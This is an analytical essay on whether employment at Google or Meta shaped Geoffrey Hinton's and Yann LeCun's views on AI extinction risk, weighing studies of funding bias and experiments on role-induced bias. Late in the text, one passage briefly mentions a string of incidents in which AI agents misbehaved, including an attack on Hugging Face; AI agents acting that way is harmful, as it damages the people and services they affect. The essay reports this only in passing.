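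That gap is enormous, but the industry didn't form ties with authors at random. Suppose authors who already doubted the harm wrote 39 of the reviews, and the industry formed ties with those who wrote 29 of these and 2 others. Barnes and Bero would then have found the same figures even if money changed nobody's mind. They would also have found them if the authors with industry ties had started with the same views as everyone else and most had changed their minds after the money arrived. Adjusting for article quality doesn't distinguish these explanations, because quality doesn't measure what the authors believed beforehand.

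The evidence on drugs is broader and the gap is smaller. In a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled dozens of comparisons between company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices and studies with other sponsors. Their 2017 update found that company-sponsored studies had favorable results about 27% more often and favorable conclusions about 34% more often. These studies were no worse by the usual checks on method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

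The companies' choices about what to test, what to compare it with and which results to publish may therefore explain the gap. Some of it could even arise without any wrongdoing, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of the drugs it expects to work. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in the sponsored studies, which looks more like biased interpretation. But here too, the companies had picked or employed the researchers.

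For technology companies, the best recent evidence concerns social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* reports that half of the social media research published in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. A fairly small group of scientists with long-lasting industry relationships accounted for the ties. Their work got more attention from other academics, policymakers and the news, and it tended to focus on topics other than the effects of platform-wide features. This difference in topics fits selection at least as well as bias, because scientists who never study a platform's overall design can still be right about what they do study.

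The forensic researchers could separate bias from selection because they hired experts themselves and lied to them about the client. Nobody can randomly assign deep-learning researchers to Meta or a university and compare their views ten years later. The real-world studies show a strong association between interests and judgment where the stakes are high, and the experiments show that even a small stake can cause bias. Neither set of studies shows how much of the tobacco gap is due to bias, so even together they don't establish that bias explains most of it.

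### From the laboratory to a senior scientist

A senior scientist estimating the chance of human extinction differs from these participants in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller.

His stake is far bigger than that of the mock litigants, who were playing for about ten dollars. Bigger stakes might mean more bias, but the bias clearly isn't proportional to the money, since the views of Spamann's students shifted a long way with no money at stake. Paying more for accuracy doesn't reliably remove the bias. When Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for a correct answer from 5 to 50 euros, the gap in factual beliefs stayed about the same. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, which may have been chance. None of these experiments offered anyone a very large sum to favor one side.

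Ambiguous evidence probably increases bias. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992), Thompson and Loewenstein had people negotiate a wage and found that giving them more background information about the dispute *increased* their bias about what was fair, apparently because each side had more facts to choose from. The debate about existential risk has a great deal of background and no judge's award to check an estimate against. Exxon's scientists had temperatures to measure, which may be why they are a poor guide to how well a corporate scientist can judge extinction risk. The size of the bias also depends on the topic in ways that are hard to foresee. In the debate experiment, the factual bias on whether to hire private military companies against terrorists was more than three times the average. Nobody has run the experiment on AI.

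Holding a role for years could bias judgment more than these studies found, or less. Participants held their roles for somewhere between 15 minutes and a few days, while Hinton spent ten years at Google and LeCun twelve at Meta. Small biases could add up, each making the next piece of evidence easier to dismiss. But Spamann's students who had their roles for five days were, if anything, less biased than those who had them for half an hour, though this is weak evidence because he didn't assign the timing randomly. The participants also mostly had no settled opinion about their case, whereas someone who has thought about machine intelligence for thirty years may be harder to sway, by an employer or by anything else.

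Having to defend their views in public may not make scientists more self-critical. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves are more likely to look for ways to defend what they said. Hinton, LeCun and Ng all committed themselves publicly years ago, and they know their admirers' views.

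As a rough estimate, the debaters' 7-point gap means that each side moved about 3.5 points from where it would otherwise have been. Near the middle of the scale, where most of their average answers lay, that changes the odds by a factor of about 1.15. If a job had the same effect on someone who would otherwise put the risk of extinction at 10%, he would say about 9%. Ten such shifts would bring him to just under 3%, and it would take nearly a hundred to reach Ng's 1 in 10,000,000. A long career might have an effect many times larger than 15 minutes of preparation, and it may not act on odds in this way. But the experiments provide much better support for the claim that a corporate role slightly shifted someone's estimate than for the claim that it explains a millionfold disagreement.

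### Averages and individuals

A group average can't show how a role affected a particular person. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, so a difference between them can be attributed to the role, but it doesn't show what any one participant would have said if assigned to the other side. An average shift of 3.5 points could mean that everyone moved by 3.5, or that one person in ten moved by 35 and the rest didn't move. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that not every expert in his study showed biased scoring.

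If the scores follow bell curves, someone who sees a single risk score from that study can correctly guess which side the expert thought was paying at best about 66% of the time, even at the largest effect (0.85 standard deviations). A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The best guess of a debater's side from their answer to a factual question is right about 55% of the time. Most of the variation between people comes from something other than the role.

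The experiments make it reasonable to suspect that people in LeCun's and Ng's positions lean somewhat toward reassuring views of AI risk, if those positions reward such views. They can't establish whether either man does, or by how much. Neither the men's own assurances nor their critics' confidence can settle the question, because mock litigants who knew about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune.

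## Hinton's departure from Google

When Hinton changed his mind, what kept him from speaking, and why he resigned are separate questions with different answers. Critics of LeCun and Ng often overlook this when they treat his resignation as something like an experiment that shows what a researcher says without an employer.

Hinton gave Google notice in April 2023. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023) broke the story in the New York Times on 1 May. Metz reported that Hinton had not signed either of two open letters about AI that spring, and that he did not want to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

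The same day, Hinton complained on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticize it. In a post quoted in Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'*, he wrote that he left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had "acted very responsibly".

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a person can avoid criticizing his employer without planning to attack it once he leaves. Most of what Hinton later said about Google was praise.

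Hinton's decision not to sign the letters is also weaker evidence of restraint by Google than it seems. One letter asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. A day after the Times story, Korn reported a different reason for CNN, that Hinton hadn't signed it because people in China wouldn't stop. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, likewise quotes him as seeing no "chance whatsoever of getting a pause". He might well have refused to sign that letter even as a full-time professor. Weeks after leaving Google, he did sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, which didn't ask anyone to pause.

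### Why he resigned

Hinton gave three reasons for leaving Google in the week he left, according to *‘We’ve discovered the secret of immortality’* (Hern, 2023). First, at 75, he said he was "not as good at the technical stuff as I used to be". Second, he could have kept a well-paid ceremonial post, but he thought it important to cut ties entirely because an employee has to keep considering how his words will affect the company's business. Third, he wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He gave Lazarus the same reasons, again starting with his age.

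One of Hinton's reasons for leaving Google fits poorly with the way critics use his case. He assumed that people discount what an employee says about his employer, and he wanted them to believe the good things he said about Google.

Journalists mostly emphasized Hinton's wish to speak out over his other reasons for leaving Google. CNN (2023) introduced him as a man who had left his job "just so he could speak freely". Hinton encouraged this version. His Twitter post gave no other reason, and Korn reported that he told CNN's Jake Tapper he wanted to "blow the whistle".

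In June 2025, Hinton tried to correct the account of why he had left Google. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, "The main reason I left Google was because I was 75". He said he wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed. He chose the precise date "so that I could talk freely at a conference at MIT", where he spoke on 3 May 2023. The episode's trailer, which appears in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, includes his remark about the conference but omits the one about retirement.

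Hinton was blunter a month later, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said the media love the story of "this honest scientist who wanted to tell the truth" and had to leave Google to do it, and added, "It's a great story and it's a myth."

In May 2023, Hinton had already given his age as his first reason for leaving Google. Otherwise, I would be wary of the tidy account he gave in retirement.

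His reasons are also compatible. His age explains why he stopped working, while his wish to speak explains why he left the week he did and turned down a ceremonial post. An academic colleague had also urged him to speak out, according to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out*. It is unknown whether he would have resigned at 65 to speak freely.

### When he changed his mind

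Hinton changed his mind while he still worked for Google, partly because of what he saw there. He told Lazarus that he had believed for 49 of his 50 years in the field that brains were better than the systems he was building. He had also assumed that machines were 30 to 50 years away from being able to outthink people.

Then PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. Hinton had long regarded this ability as a landmark, and he told Lazarus that it shocked him. Around the same time, his research at Google on low-energy hardware convinced him that digital systems can share what they learn far better than brains can. He told Bartlett that Google had systems very similar to ChatGPT a year before OpenAI released it in November 2022, and that seeing them had a big effect on him. He said the whole change took "a eureka month or two".

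Hinton said some of this in public before he resigned. In March 2023 he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take "20 years or less", Prakash reported. On 1 May he told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months.

Fortune (2023) quoted him that week as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The CBS interview shows that he had changed his view of how soon AI would surpass people before he left, although the timing of the Fortune quote could suggest that he changed it when he resigned. It is less clear when he came to think extinction was a serious possibility, because he said little about it before May.

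### What kept him quiet

On 5 May 2023, Geoff Bennett of PBS asked Hinton what he could say now that he couldn't say freely at Google. Hinton rejected the premise, replying, "It wasn't that I couldn't express it freely" (Bennett and Cuevas). He said that people who work for a company inevitably "tend to self-censor" because they think about how their words will affect it.

In 2025 Hinton added that his boss had asked him to stay, work on AI safety and say whatever he liked. He said he refused because he wouldn't have felt right saying things that damaged the company, even if he could get away with it. This account is Hinton's own, and Google's 2023 public statement thanked him for his work without mentioning an offer. But he had little reason to invent the offer, since it makes his exit look less heroic.

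His earlier behavior fits this explanation, since he had a habit of objecting in private or leaving long before he feared superintelligent AI. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work with the US military. Hinton objected too, but instead of signing, he spoke privately to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. In the newspaper profile that reported this episode, Bengio said that Hinton "could have stayed at Google and spoken out", but was too loyal to do so. Hinton had also left Carnegie Mellon University in 1987 partly because the military funded so much of his research.

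It's hard to say how much Hinton held back. When CBS asked him in March about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. About five weeks later, he told Lazarus there was "a significant chance" that it would.

Hinton's March answer sounds guarded, but the restraint seems to have affected how much he said about extinction, and how insistently, more than whether he would admit the possibility. He gave it one line in March and made it his main subject in May. He had not been especially timid in the March interview. He said that nobody should want "some big for-profit companies to decide what is true", and that people had to think hard about how to control computers that could improve themselves. And after he left Google, when Lazarus asked how likely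 it was that AI would kill billions of people, he again began by refusing to give a number.

### The 2020 disputes over research papers

Other researchers at Google faced restraints they had not chosen. In December 2020 the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a long disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Google later forced out Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the team.

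That same month, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review of its scientists' papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Insurance Journal's reprint of the investigation, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), also lists self-driving vehicles, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services as sensitive topics.

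In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that a senior manager told researchers writing a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

Google restrained some of its scientists, but that isn't good evidence that it restrained Hinton. The review covered research papers, not interviews, and human extinction is not among the topics Reuters named. Someone who warns about future superintelligence also isn't accusing any current Google product of harming people, which may be why the company was more relaxed about such warnings.

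Imposed and self-imposed restraint are harder to tell apart among people with less standing. An employee who watched Gebru lose her job might decide to keep quiet without anyone telling her to. Meredith Whittaker, who organized Google staff against the military contract, says the company pushed her out, though Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she argued that people who don't speak up when a company retaliates against their colleagues are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". Fear might explain a good deal about a junior researcher's silence, but it is a poor explanation for Hinton's, since he was a vice-president with a Turing Award whom Google wanted to keep.

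Mitchell complained to O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that Hinton had said nothing during his decade in a powerful position. Hinton thought the danger of extinction was far off, which explains most of his silence about it. He may simply have cared less about the harms that Gebru studied, such as discrimination. After he left Google and could speak freely, he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

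### Whether Google biased his beliefs

Hinton's case is good evidence that a job can restrain what a researcher says. He described his self-censorship in much the same way in 2023 and 2025, Bengio independently attributed Hinton's silence to loyalty, and Hinton became much more outspoken within days of leaving Google. He censored himself without an order from Google or much financial pressure. Hinton told Bartlett that he had joined at 65 because he needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties, and that the only way to get it was to "sell myself to a big company", but he had the money by 2023.

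Hinton's departure from Google is poor evidence that employment biases belief. Google was paying him when he became alarmed, and its systems helped to alarm him. A critic could reply that he would have become alarmed sooner at a university. Hinton regrets not thinking about safety earlier, and he told One Decision that nobody can take a company's money and "not be influenced by what's in their own interest". But he immediately described the result as self-censorship. His account wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because participants in the experiments on bias were so bad at noticing their own.

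Bengio is a better comparison. He never took a job with a technology giant, yet his concerns also grew sharply only around early 2023, when he told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. If Google delayed Hinton's change of mind, the delay doesn't seem to have been long compared with his closest counterpart in academia. The two differed more clearly in their public actions, since Bengio signed the letter asking for a pause while Hinton was still at Google. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because they are friends who talk to each other.

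The figures Hinton has given since leaving Google don't show the rise one might also expect if the company had been holding his estimate down. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) reports the latest, a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us".

| Date | Hinton's position | What he said about AI destroying humanity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | At Google | "Not inconceivable" |
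| May 2023 | Just left | "A significant chance"; when pressed, 50%, because he understood so little about what would happen |
| June 2025 | Retired | "I genuinely don't know" |
| September 2026 | Retired | A 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is not "unreasonable" |
| October 2026 | Retired | 1% |

These answers aren't strictly comparable, since the questions differed and the 50% was closer to an admission of ignorance than a forecast. Still, moving from 50% to 1% divides the odds by about a hundred, and no employer was involved. Changes this large would hide an effect as small as the one in the debating experiment. The 1% figure also reduces his disagreement with Ng from a factor of a million to a factor of a hundred thousand.

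Hinton still had a financial interest in AI after he resigned from Google. O'Brien mentions his investment in Cohere, an AI company. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called talk of an extinction-level event harmful to practical policy work.

Critics can infer little about LeCun from all this, since he didn't go quiet about extinction at Meta but ridiculed the worry.

### Colleagues who stayed

Hinton's resignation is weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe. He was rich, famous and ready to retire, so he had less to fear from speaking than most of them, and they may hold back more than he did. But he was also unusually loyal, which may have made him more reticent than they are. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, kept his job after signing the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in the same month that Hinton's departure became public.

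Nobody outside a company can count the researchers who are keeping their worries to themselves. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 5 of them warn publicly about extinction. Of the other 95, 20 might be worried and silent, or none might be, and outsiders would see the same thing. Neither critics nor the company can therefore use that silence as evidence of whether the other 95 are worried.

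Some of the AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did so anonymously, and Hinton thinks that many others hide their worries altogether. He told One Decision that many people in big companies are "downplaying the risks publicly", though he singled out Hassabis as someone who understands the risks and wants to do something about them. Hinton worked among such people for ten years, so his impression is some evidence, but he didn't say how many had told him privately that they were worried.

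## LeCun at Meta and after Meta

LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013 and left twelve years later. He played down the risk of extinction for most of that time and has continued to do so since leaving. Outsiders have to guess what Hinton kept to himself at Google, but they can compare LeCun's long public record with what his employer needed at the time.

### The charge against him

Most accusations that LeCun's job at Meta shaped his views on existential risk are brief. DailyAI reported that in autumn 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist whose institute had organized the letter asking for a pause, told LeCun in a public post that arguments for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* covered LeCun's remark that such fears were "complete B.S." under a headline calling this the attitude to expect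 from a company with "so much skin in the AI game". On internet forums, people have quoted Upton Sinclair's line about salaries against him, and one commenter assumed he wrote his tweets partly for Facebook's human resources department.

Hinton is gentler. According to The Singju Post, he told Steven Bartlett that LeCun's estimate is low because LeCun thinks people will always control what they build. But in Apocrypha's video debate *Geoffrey Hinton vs Yann LeCun* (2025), Hinton mentions an argument the two never settled. LeCun had said that the good guys will always have more resources than the bad guys, and so can use AI to stop its misuse. Hinton asked whether Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was a good guy, and LeCun said yes. Hinton disagrees, partly because of "the things that have gone on at Meta".

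This is more precise than the accusations of bias above, though Hinton didn't present it as one. If LeCun's reassurance depends on powerful people behaving well, and he thinks too highly of the powerful person who employed him, his job could have affected a step in his argument.

Several facts support a fuller case that LeCun's job shaped his views. By the summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and did not work for a technology giant, were warning about extinction, while LeCun, an executive at Meta, was ridiculing the idea. He was most outspoken in 2023 and 2024, when governments were drafting rules that threatened Meta's strategy, and he campaigned against those rules himself. He had also defended the company on subjects far from his own research. However, Hinton changed his mind while Google was still paying him, so the division by employer is partly an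 accident of when he resigned.

### What Meta stood to gain

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a text. In summer 2023, Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. LeCun calls Llama open source, though he admits that Meta does not release the training data or most of the training code.

LeCun explained Meta's business reasons for giving Llama away in *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source* (2024), an episode of the podcast On With Kara Swisher. He said a company that sells access to a model may have a reason to keep it closed, but Meta's AI tools are part of services funded by advertising. Meta therefore loses little revenue by giving the model away, and it gets ideas and improvements from outsiders. He cited 650 million downloads of Llama and 85,000 projects based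 on it. He didn't mention that free models also make it harder for OpenAI or Google to charge much for theirs.

Meta's strategy of releasing models openly made sense only if existential risk was low or a long way off. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can switch it off if it proves dangerous, but nobody can recall 650 million downloads, so anyone who thought the next model might help cause a catastrophe would want Meta to keep it secure. The strategy therefore gave Meta a clearer interest than some of its rivals had in reassuring people about the risk. OpenAI could have operated under a licensing system, and might even have gained if licenses kept out competitors.

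Several rules threatened the strategy. LeCun signed an open letter to President Biden against his 2023 executive order on AI, which singled out models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. He also objected to a similar threshold in the European Union's AI Act. LeCun told Swisher that a developer above the threshold had to "basically get a license from the government". He overstated the executive order's requirements, which were to report on training and safety tests, not to get permission.

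He also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and allowed the state to sue them. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. LeCun objected that rules on research would make open source "too risky for any company to distribute". That risk was also a commercial problem for Meta. He does accept rules for finished products, which include Meta's AI assistant, a product that had nearly 600 million monthly users.

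LeCun therefore did have an interest in people seeing AI as low-risk, at least from 2023. Before then, that interest was much vaguer. Facebook presumably preferred people to feel good about AI, but it had no Llama models to protect, and no major government was close to restricting AI research because of extinction risk.

LeCun's views may have matched Meta's strategy partly because he influenced it. When Zuckerberg approached him in 2013, LeCun set three conditions: he would stay in New York, keep his professorship, and publish all the lab's research and code. After ChatGPT appeared, according to Futurism, he agreed to build a language model for Meta on condition that it be open and free. About forty people, from Zuckerberg down, then met for two hours a week over several months to debate whether to open Llama 2. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's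 chief technology officer, argued hard for release.

LeCun helped to write Meta's position, so it is hard to accuse him of just repeating it. But he also had a reason other than salary to want the risk to be low, because he had told his colleagues that release was safe. The debating experiments suggest that arguing for a side can shift people's beliefs even when they aren't paid to take it. He made his "preposterously ridiculous" remark in June 2023, weeks before Meta released Llama 2.

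### His replies

LeCun usually answers by pointing out how freely he speaks. "I'm not doing corporate speech, as you can tell," he told Swisher, who had just read out posts in which he called Donald Trump a threat to democracy. Zuckerberg had recently dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says he could stay silent, "but it's not so much my style". He also told Swisher he doesn't do policy at Meta, which is a little hard to reconcile with the letter to Biden.

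His professorship is a better answer. When he took the Facebook job, he told the NYU Center for Data Science that he would go on teaching and keep his lab there. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Yann LeCun*, still lists him as a professor there. He could have left Meta at any time in those twelve years and still had a career, though he would have given up an executive's pay and a research organization that grew to 500 people.

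LeCun has also argued that corporate interests bias other people's claims about AI. When Ng accused big technology companies in 2023 of lying about the risk, LeCun replied that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was releasing its models and not lying, VentureBeat reported. He added that some other companies' leaders were sincerely worried, but wrong. By May 2026 he was telling people not to listen to chief executives on AI and jobs because of their vested interest, according to *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026). If vested interest is a good reason to discount chief executives' claims, it is also a good reason to discount those LeCun made as Meta's chief AI scientist.

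Most of these replies address whether LeCun's speech was restrained, but a careful critic should ask whether his job biased his beliefs. The forensic experts who shifted their risk scores toward whoever was paying them weren't following orders either, and they would presumably have said they were independent. Of LeCun's defenses, only his professorship bears much on biased belief, because it reduced what he stood to lose.

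### Before Facebook, and the early years

The best evidence of whether LeCun's job shaped his views would be a statement about extinction from before Facebook hired him in December 2013, but he doesn't seem to have made one. The nearest thing is a social media post from earlier that year, which Gary Marcus quotes in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014). LeCun, then at NYU, complained that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims for it, often to impress potential investors. He was writing about hype and its effects, not about danger. Still, the post shows that he distrusted dramatic claims about AI before he joined Facebook, and the claim that AI may kill everyone is among the most dramatic.

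In February 2014, two months after LeCun started the job, Piatetsky asked him whether AI would reach the "Singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines surpass people and progress escapes human control (*Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, 2014). LeCun said that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". By 2016 he was discussing the danger directly. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun put any risk of an "AI apocalypse" at least a few decades in the future. Muehlhauser replied that this was probably right and that people like him had been saying so all along.

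The same year, LeCun said on Quora that he didn't think AI would become an existential threat, according to City A.M.'s *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. He acknowledged that it wasn't impossible, "but we would have to be very stupid to let that happen." In *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017), he said human-level AI was decades away and thought an attack by malevolent robots was even less likely. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun added that machines have no instinct to dominate because they never evolved.

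| Date | LeCun's position | Human-level AI | Danger to humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | NYU | Complains of hype | No known statement |
| February 2014 | Facebook | "A matter of time" | No clear statement |
| 2016–17 | Facebook | Decades away | Very unlikely, but not impossible |
| June 2023 | Meta | Many years away | "Preposterously ridiculous" |
| December 2024 | Meta | Five or six years at the earliest, probably ten or more | "Complete B.S." |
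| October 2026 | AMI Labs | Needs a new kind of system | Not worried "at all" |

LeCun's early skepticism was ordinary for his field. In the mid-2010s Bengio, who worked at a university in Montreal, also publicly criticized hype about killer robots, and Hinton still thought that machines able to outthink people were decades away. LeCun stated his opinion publicly years before Meta had a strong commercial reason to favor it, which counts against the idea that Meta's strategy produced the opinion.

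LeCun's job at Meta may still have had an effect. He might have changed his mind if he had worked somewhere else, as might Maria, the hypothetical researcher who stayed skeptical at her company while AI improved. Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds around early 2023, but LeCun didn't, and Meta's stake in the question rose sharply at that time. A critic can reasonably find that suspicious, but it compares one man with two of his friends, one of whom was working for Google.

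LeCun's statements did change in two ways. In 2017 he forecast that human-level AI was decades away, but by 2024 he put it at perhaps ten years. Meanwhile, he grew more dismissive of the danger. In 2016 he was still giving the fact that human-level AI was far off as a reason not to worry, so one might have expected him to worry at least a little more as his forecast shortened. Biased belief often looks like this from outside, with a person keeping a conclusion after one of the reasons for it has weakened.

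LeCun could reasonably reply that he relied mainly on the claim that people would build the machines sensibly, which a shorter timetable doesn't refute. His harsher language may not reflect a lower estimate of the risk, either. In 2016 he was answering a question on a website. By 2023 heads of government were taking extinction seriously, partly on the advice of his friends. He thought they were about to wreck open research as a result, and people get ruder in that situation whoever employs them.

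### Where he sided with Meta and where he didn't

LeCun's most loyal statements were about Facebook's effects on society, not extinction. In March 2021, when critics were blaming Facebook for the polarization of American politics, he wrote on Twitter that polarization had fallen in many countries that used Facebook just as much, and added, "I blame cable news and talk radio." The Next Web (2021) remarked that he had defended his company on Twitter before. TIME also describes him strongly defending Facebook's use of AI against hate speech.

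He may well have been right on both subjects. But the causes of political polarization are far from his research, and it's hard to imagine him taking up the question so warmly if he had only ever been a professor at NYU. These episodes are probably better evidence that his job influenced him than anything he said about extinction, because he had technical views of his own on that subject.

LeCun's views on language models were awkward for Meta. Fortune (2023) reported that he predicted at a company event in June 2023 that they would be a passing fad. He told Swisher that he had never believed that making them bigger would produce human-level intelligence. Meta expected to spend between $38 billion and $40 billion that year, and was putting more and more of its effort into such models. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* notes that LeCun considered them a dead end only as a route to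 superintelligence.

In 2025, Meta made superintelligence its goal. That June it hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of a company that prepares training data, as part of a $14 billion deal. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, describes Wang as the leader of Meta's flagship superintelligence project. LeCun kept saying publicly that language models wouldn't lead to superintelligence. He later told the Financial Times that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop, but that he wouldn't change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported the interview.

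LeCun's statement about language models went against Meta's interest, since it would hurt the company if people believed it. He wouldn't have kept making it if Meta had been restraining him. But his independence about language models doesn't show that he was also independent about extinction, for two reasons.

LeCun's claim that language models can't lead to superintelligence supports his reassurance about extinction. If he is right, today's most impressive systems don't need emergency rules. The claim was only partly against Meta's interest, because it embarrassed the company in front of its investors but helped it with regulators.

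LeCun's interests also differed from Meta's. He had spent years there developing an alternative to language models, and every researcher who came to doubt them was a possible recruit for his program. When he said publicly that language models were a dead end, he was promoting his own work as well as annoying his boss. His quarrel with his boss therefore doesn't rule out bias in his beliefs.

Working at Meta doesn't require skepticism about existential risk, at least not now. Euronews' *Meta-KI-Chef warnt* (2026) reported on 23 November that Meta's current AI chief had warned society not to hand over control to a superintelligence. This is weaker evidence about LeCun's time there than it looks, because Meta had become much less open with its models by 2026 and so had less reason to fear rules against open release.

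### Why he left

Fortune (2025) reported on 11 November, citing the Financial Times, that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave Meta to start a company. He confirmed this later that month. He did not leave to talk about AI risk, and none of his explanations for leaving mentions it.

Zuckerberg had created a new unit, TBD Lab, to connect the company's language-model group with FAIR, the research laboratory that LeCun had founded. LeCun complained at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, that FAIR was then drawn into the new unit's short-term goals and that there was talk of restricting what its scientists could publish. Such restrictions would have broken one of the three conditions he set in 2013. Wang, who was 28, had technically become his boss. LeCun told the Financial Times that staying had become "politically difficult". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he gave another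 audience a simpler reason: he wanted to build world models and thought language models were a dead end.

As LeCun left Meta, he made several statements that reflected badly on the company. He called Wang inexperienced and predicted that more of Meta's AI staff would leave. He also admitted that the published test results for Llama 4, the language model that Meta released in April 2025, had been "fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. Outsiders had noticed this almost at once, but confirmation from the company's chief AI scientist carried more weight.

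LeCun had been holding something back at Meta, and his remarks about Llama 4 and Wang are what we would expect if his job had restrained him. This makes his exit much more informative about his views on extinction risk. He was willing to embarrass Meta in front of a journalist. If he had secretly thought the company was helping to build something that might kill everyone, it would be odd for him to bring up the benchmarks instead.

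### What he has said since

LeCun's statements about extinction since leaving Meta are as dismissive as those he made there, and arguably more so. In May 2026 he called the fears "extremely destructive" and said some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). At VivaTech he said anyone who wanted to block the technology as too dangerous was "a medieval obscurantist", and compared them to the authorities who resisted the printing press.

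LeCun's fullest statement is his interview with Fortune of 1 October 2026. In the text of Forlini's article, "zero concerns" refers to the recent string of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, including the July attack on Hugging Face, which LeCun called "totally preventable". The headline applies the phrase to human extinction instead. Forlini does write that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Constantin, reporting on the interview a day later, also separates the two remarks.

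The headline doesn't exaggerate LeCun's skepticism about extinction, but it leaves out his remark that such incidents don't bother him. That remark is more surprising, because someone can rule out extinction and still be bothered by them.

In the same interview, given in a café near the New York offices of his own AI company, he complained that Amodei and Altman were frightening the public. He called their warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and bad for the AI industry.

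Less than two weeks later he was in Seoul for a discussion of AI in industry. Park Ji-eun of the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reported that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to slow development. He said that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions, and in 2024 he told Swisher that language models were close to their limit. He seems willing to revise his view of what AI can do, but this hasn't changed his opinion about the danger.

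### The company he founded

AMI Labs has raised about a billion dollars. LeCun is its executive chairman and leaves daily management to its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, because he considers himself "too disorganized for this, and also too old". The company is building on V-JEPA, a design LeCun created at Meta, which learns from video and spatial data how the physical world behaves. Fortune (2025) mentions robotics, transportation and health care as possible uses.

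LeCun therefore has a new commercial interest in place of his old one at Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, points out that while LeCun predicts trouble for companies that depend on language models, he is "also selling the alternative". In Seoul, LeCun said that robots would need a completely new kind of AI that can predict what to do next, which is roughly what AMI Labs hopes to sell.

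LeCun doubted language models before he had a company that profits from that view, and he did so while working at Meta, which would have preferred him not to. This is a case of selection, since his existing belief led him to his job at AMI Labs, though unusually he created the job himself. It would be unfair to attribute his doubts to the billion dollars, but the money will make it harder for him to drop them if they turn out to be wrong.

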